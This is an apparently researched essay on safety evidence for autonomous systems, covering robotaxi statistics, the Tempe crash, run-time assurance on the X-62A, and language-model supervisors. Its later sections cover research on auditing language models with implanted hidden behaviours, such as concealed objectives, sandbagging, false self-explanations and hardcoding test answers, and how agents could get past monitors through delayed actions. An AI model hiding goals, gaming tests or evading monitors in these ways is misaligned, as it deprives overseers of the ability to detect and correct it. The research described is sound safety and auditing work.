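Simulation is also the main evidence that Waymo offers on fatalities. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because these scenarios are built from human mistakes, they cannot show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that no human driver would have had.

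### When the evidence stops applying

The zero-failure rule assumes that r stays constant, and Weng and colleagues likewise assume that the system does not change during testing. Waymo regularly updates its software but combines the miles from all releases, because separating them would leave too few for each. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove about 92 million miles in the four areas it had served longest. At that pace, a single release would need about 18 months to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. A release replaced sooner would have too few miles of its own to establish its fatality rate by this rule.

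Most updates probably change little, but someone has to judge that from the code, tests and simulation, and the judgment can be wrong. On the X-29A, a small change to the gains reduced the phase margin more than the engineers had predicted. Waymo bases its decision to release software on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than on the crash record. It uses the crash data afterwards to check the process.

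A new city changes the plant. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, weighted for where Waymo drives. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, which is some reason to expect similar results in similar cities. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

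Rare conditions can cause failures even in a familiar city. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo cars had several times driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The average crash rate did not reveal this fault, because the cars seldom encountered such closures. If a fault always killed someone in a situation that arises once in a billion miles, a fleet would have a 76 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without encountering that situation. In a city where the situation is fifty times as common, the fault alone would cause five fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

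### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Teoh and colleagues name this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

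According to the car's logs, its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, although from outside, its failure to brake in time could also have meant that the sensors had not detected her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not near a crosswalk and the software was not designed to account for people crossing elsewhere.

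The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs 26 metres to stop from that speed. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it was slightly too late to stop, but full braking would have cut the speed at impact to about 15 miles per hour. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

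An inspector could have found much of this before the crash, because the missing provision for people outside crosswalks, the discarded positions and the one-second wait were all design decisions visible in the code or documents. Together they implied that the car might not stop for someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Mileage would have been a poor way to find the problem, since even 3 million miles without a death would only have shown a rate below 100 deaths per 100 million miles. A falsification search could have found it in simulation, but only if the scenario model allowed people to cross there. Engineers who had left such people out of the software might well have left them out of the simulator.

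Inspecting the software would not have given the probability of a death, which depended on how often people crossed such roads at night and how the classifier responded to a person with a bicycle. The classifier had learned its responses from data, so an inspector could not have found them in the design documents. An inspector also could not have learned from the code that the operator would be watching a video on a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The investigators knew which six seconds of the log to read, while an inspector before the crash would have had to pick out the relevant decisions from all the others in the software.

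## The X-62A and language-model supervisors: certifying the limits around an unverified controller

Engineers can avoid having to prove a complex controller safe by using a monitor and a simple backup controller to override it when necessary, an approach called run-time assurance. The monitor checks the state of the plant many times a second and passes on the complex controller's commands as long as the backup could still keep the plant out of danger. It intervenes just before the backup would lose that ability. In the oldest form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control completely to the backup.

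American F-16s have carried such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex controller in this case was the pilot, whom nobody could have verified. The system needed only data on the aircraft's motion, a map of the terrain and a recovery manoeuvre that worked.

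### Safe sets and a braking car

A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour has not broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but it is about to. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only states from which a given controller can keep obeying the rules forever. Once the system is in the safe set, that controller keeps it there, a property called forward invariance.

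Suppose a car is d metres from the wall, moves towards it at v metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it is in the safe set as long as

h = d − v²/10

is zero or more. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 40 metres. A Simplex monitor leaves the driver alone at greater distances and brakes fully at 40 metres.

In practice the monitor has to act a little earlier, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car may be 2 metres closer and moving at 20.3 metres per second by the next check. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor must brake if the distance is below about 43.2 metres.

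A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. The function h qualifies as one if, in every safe state, the controller has some command available that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller h becomes, the more slowly it may fall, so it can approach zero but never cross it. For the car, dh/dt is −v − vu/5, where u is the acceleration. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

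u ≤ 5(h/2v − 1).

At 20 metres per second, it gives these limits:

| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | +2.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |

A safety filter lets through any command within the limit and replaces any other with the closest permitted one. Full braking is always within the limit, so there is always a permitted command.

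Neither calculation depends on how the driver chooses commands. The guarantee is the same for a neural network, a careful human or a random number generator, so engineers don't need to know how the controller works internally. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller, whereas a proof based on a network's weights, like those for ACAS Xu, no longer applies once the weights change.

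The model of the plant has to be right. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking 40 metres from a wall hits it at about 9 metres per second, however good the monitor's software is. Engineers can design for the wet road by having the monitor brake at 50 metres, but it will then intervene more often on dry roads. They also have to include the limits of the actuators. A backup that assumed the tail surfaces move instantly would have repeated the error that destroyed the X-15-3.

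Nobody can prove a safe set without knowing the plant's equations. For this case, Yu, Zikelic and Henzinger (2025), in *Neural control and certificate repair via runtime monitoring*, watch for violations and retrain the neural controller and its barrier function on them. This made the controllers safer in two test problems, but the evidence for the method is experimental.

The backup usually needs verification in advance too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoided this requirement by checking the backup's commands while the system runs. Both controllers can then be black boxes. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Safety then depends even more on the monitor and the plant model,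 which have to catch the mistakes of both controllers.

For most aircraft there is no formula as simple as v²/10, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state. It checks that the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. Errors in the model and the sensors distort the prediction more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

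Hobbs and colleagues do not present run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. Even with a backup, the system's failure rate depends on how often the main controller needs it. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the main controller needs it every hour, the system fails about once in 1,000 hours. The accepted rate for the most serious failures in commercial aviation is about one in a billion flight hours. To meet that rate, the main controller can need the backup only once in a million hours, and someone has to find evidence that it does so that rarely.

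### Learned agents in a real F-16

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental controllers. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's protection system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches any of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models, but left the safety trips unchanged.

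In December 2022, agents developed for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, flew the X-62A for the first time. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the programme went from simulated dogfights to a real fighter in less than three years. The agents had taught themselves to fight through billions of simulated engagements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, these simulations originally had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added structural limits before the live flights.

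The aircraft made 12 flights that month, shared between the DARPA agents and agents from an Air Force laboratory. Engineers could swap agents in minutes. They could also revise an agent with data from a flight and fly it again within hours. An official quoted in Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* says the safety trips made these quick revisions possible without airworthiness problems. Over 21 test flights, the DARPA team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

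In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, though who won is classified. The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had very little time to prevent a collision. The pilots on board could disengage the agent with a switch and never did so during the dogfights, but this doesn't show how often the agents approached one of the 200 automatic limits.

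The record is thin evidence about the agents. By the same reasoning as for robotaxis, 21 flights without an accident are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an accident on one flight in eight. Even that calculation assumes a fixed controller, and the team was constantly changing this one. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, who flew as a safety pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots". Yet the school rated every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight. That rating makes sense only because it rested on the safety trips, the pilots and the test rules.

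Those rules narrowed the operating envelope considerably. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a flight test of a neural controller with its own run-time filter. It treats the safety trips as a second layer behind that filter, and restricts the test to good weather, planned scenarios and altitudes that rule out hitting the ground.

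The project certified some limits around the agents and relied on tests for the requirements that depended on the agents' own behaviour. According to a Pentagon statement in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team trained and tested the agents to avoid collisions and follow combat training rules "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy".

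A safety trip takes control of the aircraft away from the controller, which ends the manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. If the margin is large, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes in more of the backup command, until the backup has full control at the boundary. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them.

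A human flew the aircraft in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related filter around a neural controller, but only in simulation, using a model of the X-62A identified from flight data. Blending is not clearly the better design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that blending is hard to verify because control passes continuously between the two sources. It also criticises barrier-function filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step, because they need a lot of computing and can chatter (switch rapidly between commands). It prefers Simplex for systems with little computing power and tight deadlines.

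The flights have since moved to harder tasks. In a project announced in February 2026, a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles at more than 100 test points, and The Aviationist (2026) reports that engineers again sent updates to the aircraft within hours. In April, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a parallel series of tests included new safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits the user sets. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot can switch between human and AI control.

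### A language model that sets the targets

A language model that takes seconds to answer is too slow to keep an F-16 in the air, but it can choose targets for a fast conventional controller that does the stabilising. Du and Chan call a model in this role a supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, it sets a temperature, a speed limit or a controller gain, and the fast controller uses that value until the next one arrives.

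They treat slow answers as delays, failed calls as lost messages, and wrong answers as disturbances. After a failed call, the controller keeps the old value. They also account for the model writing numbers as text, which makes its targets come in steps, as if rounded.

Du and Chan's stability template requires the fast loop to be input-to-state stable, meaning that its initial error dies away and a limited disturbance causes only a limited deviation. If the model's errors are also limited, the whole system should stay within a band around its ideal behaviour. The band widens with the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this a template rather than a theorem because each application must supply its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing.

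Take a fast loop that obeys

dx/dt = −2x + w,

where x is the plant's deviation from the ideal target, time is in seconds, and w is the disturbance due to the model. If the model's target is wrong by δ, the controller steers towards δ instead of zero, so w = 2δ. An error of at most 0.2 in the target therefore keeps w between −0.4 and 0.4. A constant w of 0.4 brings x to rest at 0.2, and no smaller or varying w can hold it further away. Whatever the starting point, x settles within 0.2 of zero.

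Delays, rounding and failed calls can use up that allowance even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the ideal target drifts by 0.002 a second, the software calls the model once a minute, and each answer takes 10 seconds. A target can then be up to 70 seconds out of date before the next one replaces it, an error of 0.14. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 adds up to 0.05, for a total of 0.19. If one call fails, the old target stays in use for another minute and the error from drift alone reaches 0.26.

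Wrong answers are the greater difficulty, because Du and Chan can only put an upper bound on the probability that an error exceeds a given size. If that probability is 1 per cent per call for an error above 0.2, then at one call a minute, or 1,440 a day, the operator should expect about 14 such errors a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none in an hour is 55 per cent, and the chance of having none in a day is about one in two million.

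The 1 per cent figure also does not limit the size of a breach. If one answer is so wrong that w = 10, x rises within two seconds to nearly 5, which is 25 times the intended limit. The controller then holds x there until the next answer, and for a minute longer if that call fails.

A 95 per cent chance of a full year without a breach would require an error rate of about one call in ten million. To confirm that rate by testing, an assessor would need about 30 million acceptable answers in a row, which would take 58 years at one a minute. A limit that holds with high probability on each call is therefore a poor basis for a lasting guarantee.

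A simple filter gives a much better guarantee. Suppose engineers know that every target between −0.2 and 0.2 is safe for this plant. If the software limits the model's targets to that range, x settles within 0.2 of zero and stays there, whatever the model writes. A bad choice within the range can worsen performance but not make the plant unsafe. As with the car, the guarantee comes from the limit and the fast loop, so engineers don't need to know anything about the model.

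Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken the more directly a language model acts on the plant. They are strongest when the model writes control code that engineers verify with conventional methods before use, and weakest when the model issues the commands itself or plans and acts through tools. Some designs then add an external monitor that translates the user's rules into formal logic and vetoes any action that would break them. Others use conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets a planner ask for help when its uncertainty is too high. This limits the chance of error on each call but doesn't eliminate it, so errors still add up over many calls.

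### Agents that act through software tools

Run-time assurance has two requirements that cars and aircraft happen to meet. Engineers must be able to express the harm as a limit on variables that the monitor can measure, such as distance or acceleration. They also need a backup that can keep the system safe starting from any state the monitor permits.

For a programming agent such as Codex, some limits are easy to express. Software can cap the agent's spending, refuse network connections or block commands that write outside a certain folder. But whether deleting a file is harmful may depend on whether anybody has another copy, and whether an email is fraudulent depends on facts not on the computer. Nobody can write an h that a monitor could calculate for these harms.

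The difference between the constraint set and the safe set causes trouble even when the rule is clear. Suppose the monitor forbids the agent to delete records, and the agent writes a program that will delete them at midnight. No record is missing before midnight, just as the car has not yet hit the wall. To catch the deletion in advance, the monitor would have to predict what the program will do, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

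Stopping the agent is the obvious backup, but it may not stop everything the agent has started, such as the midnight program, whereas a stopped car stays where it is. Stopping the agent also does not recall a message it has already sent, and interrupting it halfway through moving a database may be worse than letting it finish. An agent with a free choice of tools therefore generally meets neither requirement.

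Engineers can change the plant to make the agent easier to supervise. If the agent works on a disposable copy of a computer with no outside connection, deleting the copy is a backup that works from every state, and the only variable to monitor is traffic across the boundary. Similarly, a bank could hold the agent's payments for a day so that they can still be cancelled. The guarantee then depends on the boundary being as closed as the engineers believe, which is an assumption about the plant, like an assumption about a road's grip. The guarantee also ends when somebody uses the agent's work outside the copy, because a program that did nothing harmful in isolation may do harm on a connected computer.

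## AuditBench: finding implanted behaviours with and without access to activations

Running an agent in a disposable copy of a computer limits the damage it can do, but anyone who wants to use the agent elsewhere has to know how it tends to behave. Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs to learn this. Since 2025, several groups have tested the question by training a hidden behaviour into a language model and measuring which auditors can find it and with which tools.

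### What counts as evidence about a model

Casper and colleagues raise three other objections to black-box audits besides the huge number of possible inputs. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot study the parts of a product separately, and so cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The model's own explanations help little, because they often do not match the reasoning behind its answers. Seeing a failure only in the outputs also gives the auditor few clues about its cause.

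White-box access allows stronger searches for inputs that make the model fail, because a program can use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input affects the output. Many black-box attacks only approximate this, by estimating gradients from a large number of queries or by reusing an attack computed on a model with public weights. White-box access also lets auditors train the model further to see whether suppressed abilities return.

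Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. Testing can only produce examples for or against. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers. But a successful classifier would not show that the model does adjust them, because a model may represent a user's politics without acting on them.

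Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors can establish how a particular model behaves from its outputs, but not from its training data, training procedure or network design, since the same data, procedure or design can produce many different models. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Black-box tests also work on systems of different designs and expose fewer trade secrets. They therefore treat black-box access as the minimum, but accept that auditors often need more, for example to judge whether the developer followed good practice.

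Casper and colleagues also want auditors to run the model, and the weights are as much a part of the finished system as its outputs are. The two papers still disagree about how much auditors gain by looking inside a model they can already question freely. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice, but that assumes the model does not recognise tests.

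### Games with human auditors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, which grades answers automatically during training. Teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. One of the techniques used was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recognisable features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

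Three successes in four attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent for the true success rate. Players cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so games like this produce few results.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a team had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team judged only one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. In the first round it wrongly flagged all three models that were not deliberately underperforming. Both black-box and white-box evidence misled the team. Taylor and colleagues note that a detection rate cannot be estimated from so few models and a single team of auditors.

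### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed without remembering the answer. They built 56 target models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

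Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers combined two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. To implant a behaviour with transcripts, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To implant it with documents, they trained the model on 40,000 invented reports that a fictitious model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour in evaluations. They then told the trained model that it was PRISM-4.

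Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected confessions with an automated questioner and rewrote them to remove the revealing parts. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning, and the other with KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid. KTO suppressed confessions more effectively, but models trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on transcripts.

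The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. Another model, which knew the answer, counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared chat alone with chat plus one of 12 tools. They ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times on each target, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

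### The tools

Five of the tools use the target's activations:

- Two tools use steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the model writes its answer. For honesty steering, the pattern is the difference between the model's activations on honest and dishonest responses. For the other, it is the difference between its activations on reply openings that draw out confessions and on ordinary ones.
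- The sparse autoencoder lists the strongest features at each point in the text, with a description of each.
- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of the words that the model is leaning towards at that stage.
- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language.

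The black-box tools change how the investigator samples text. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues from there. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. Text completion removes the chat format and has the target continue raw text. The fourth tool supplies conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, has already conducted.

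Sheshadri and colleagues also built "scaffolded" versions of the first three, in which a helper model writes many different prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results. These tools count as black-box, but they need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window offers.

### Results

| Tool added to chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
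| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but their lead depends on how the target models were trained. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of investigations when supervised fine-tuning was used to train the models not to confess, and in 82.6 per cent when KTO was used. Its overall success rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on models trained on transcripts. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can easily produce a similar document when given a text to continue, but a real model with an unwanted behaviour may never have been trained on a description of it.

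The effect of the white-box tools varied similarly. On document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the corresponding transcript-trained models, they changed it by less than one point. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones. The four groups are the same size, so these changes average roughly zero.

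The transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent across tools. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Results for individual behaviours show more clearly what a tool can contribute. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about AI governance. The count was 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. No white-box tool helped the investigator find that another model favours Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator found this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model was trained, because the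 model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### Why good evidence did not lead to better answers

Some tools that produced accurate clues in separate tests failed to improve the investigations. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator agents often did not use the tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model in the scaffolded versions makes up for this by automatically trying many different inputs.

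A tool could also distract the investigator. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas. They did better on one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which they identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they identified strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. Honesty steering reduced success more because steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

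A relevant clue does not identify the behaviour by itself. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger investigator might use the same tools better. The benchmark therefore measures how useful a tool was to one agent, which understates the information the tool provides.

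### Pando: when the model's explanation is false

If a model will describe its own behaviour, an auditor has little need to examine its internal computation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training models to differ in whether they explained themselves truthfully. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed attributes. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of these attributes. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third to give a false rule based on other attributes, and a third learned no explanation.

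An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its decisions on 90 other cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of about two points either way:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
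| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain its decision worked best when the explanation was true, but the two gradient methods worked better when it was missing or false. One of these, relevance patching, is a refined gradient method that scores how much each attribute contributed to the decision. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of features through the network, gave no reliable benefit.

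Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores to find out why. Whether an attribute was part of the hidden rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only 2 per cent in scores from the logit lens. Another 47 per cent of the variation in the logit lens scores was explained by which attribute was being tested. The logit lens detected, for instance, that the model was reading about a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision.

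They also derived a limit on what any white-box tool can add. If the best possible predictor already has the ten decisions, the explanation and the new case, a tool's output can raise its accuracy by at most

√(I/2),

where I is the extra information that the output contains about the model's decision, measured in nats. A nat is a unit of information, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer contains about 0.69 of them. If a tool only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking, I is zero and so is the gain.

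One comparison method was a program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote among them, without using a language model or the audited model's internals. It scored 77.1 per cent on models with no explanation and 78.5 per cent on those with a false one, close to relevance patching. It had an advantage because the form of the hidden rule was built into it. Similarly, a tester of a finite-state machine can do far more after learning how many states the machine may have. Auditors of real models rarely have such knowledge.

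### Behaviours that nobody implanted

A model with an implanted behaviour may differ from one that developed an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for unexpected behaviour in existing models and used experiments to find its causes.

In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigators renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake once in 30 attempts. Gemma had inferred the range from the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

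Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments into a test of interpretability tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from OpenAI and Google, so a weak predictor is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

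The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that affected the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that implanted behaviours are easier to spot because they can add something to the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

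In this test, the predictor could only read activations, because changing the prompt would have answered the question directly. Anyone who can query the model can change the prompt, and for these behaviours that gives better evidence than any of the three tools. Interpretability would be most useful where no simple change to the prompt can settle the question, but the test does not cover such cases. It also leaves out methods that use the weights or gradients, which did best in Pando.

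### How far implanted behaviours resemble natural ones

Two models can show the same behaviour equally often but differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues implanted three harmless habits in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training until the habits appeared at similar rates. An investigator with an activation oracle identified the habit in 41.1 per cent of cases on average. The researchers then used each model's answers to train a different model that had not seen the original training data. The new models showed the habits about as often, but the investigator's success rate fell to 16.3 per cent. Mixing the habit into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise, also tended to make it harder to find.

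The tools worked best when they could compare the altered model with the original. An auditor of a new commercial model may be unable to make this comparison, because nobody has a version that is identical except for the unwanted behaviour.

These results suggest that benchmarks tend to overstate how well white-box tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that benchmarks can also understate it, because training can damage a model in ways that make its behaviour harder to read. They retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method and recovered much of the conversational ability that the original training had destroyed. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most ability. The damage also affected the black-box comparison, since some of the original models gave no reason when asked for one. Pando may therefore understate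 how well both white-box and black-box methods work.

Wang and colleagues also built 163 medical models with a bias related to patients' race, sex or age. All three of their white-box tools helped an auditor find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. Black-box audits succeeded most often on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

Some implanted behaviours may be weak. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, worked with the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built from Qwen 3 14B. Kane and Jiao's team tested seven, selected by how clearly each showed its hidden behaviour compared with the original Qwen model. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original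 Llama did. Even so, if a behaviour is weak, an investigation may fail more because of the target model than because of the tool.

### What a failed search shows

Every AuditBench target has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. The investigator also gets credit if one of its ten predictions is right, whereas a real auditor would have to work out which one. Suppose that an auditor can do this reliably, and initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. That probability should fall to 39 per cent if an investigation by chat alone finds nothing, and to 30 per cent if an investigation with scaffolded text completion finds nothing. Neither result is close to sufficient evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

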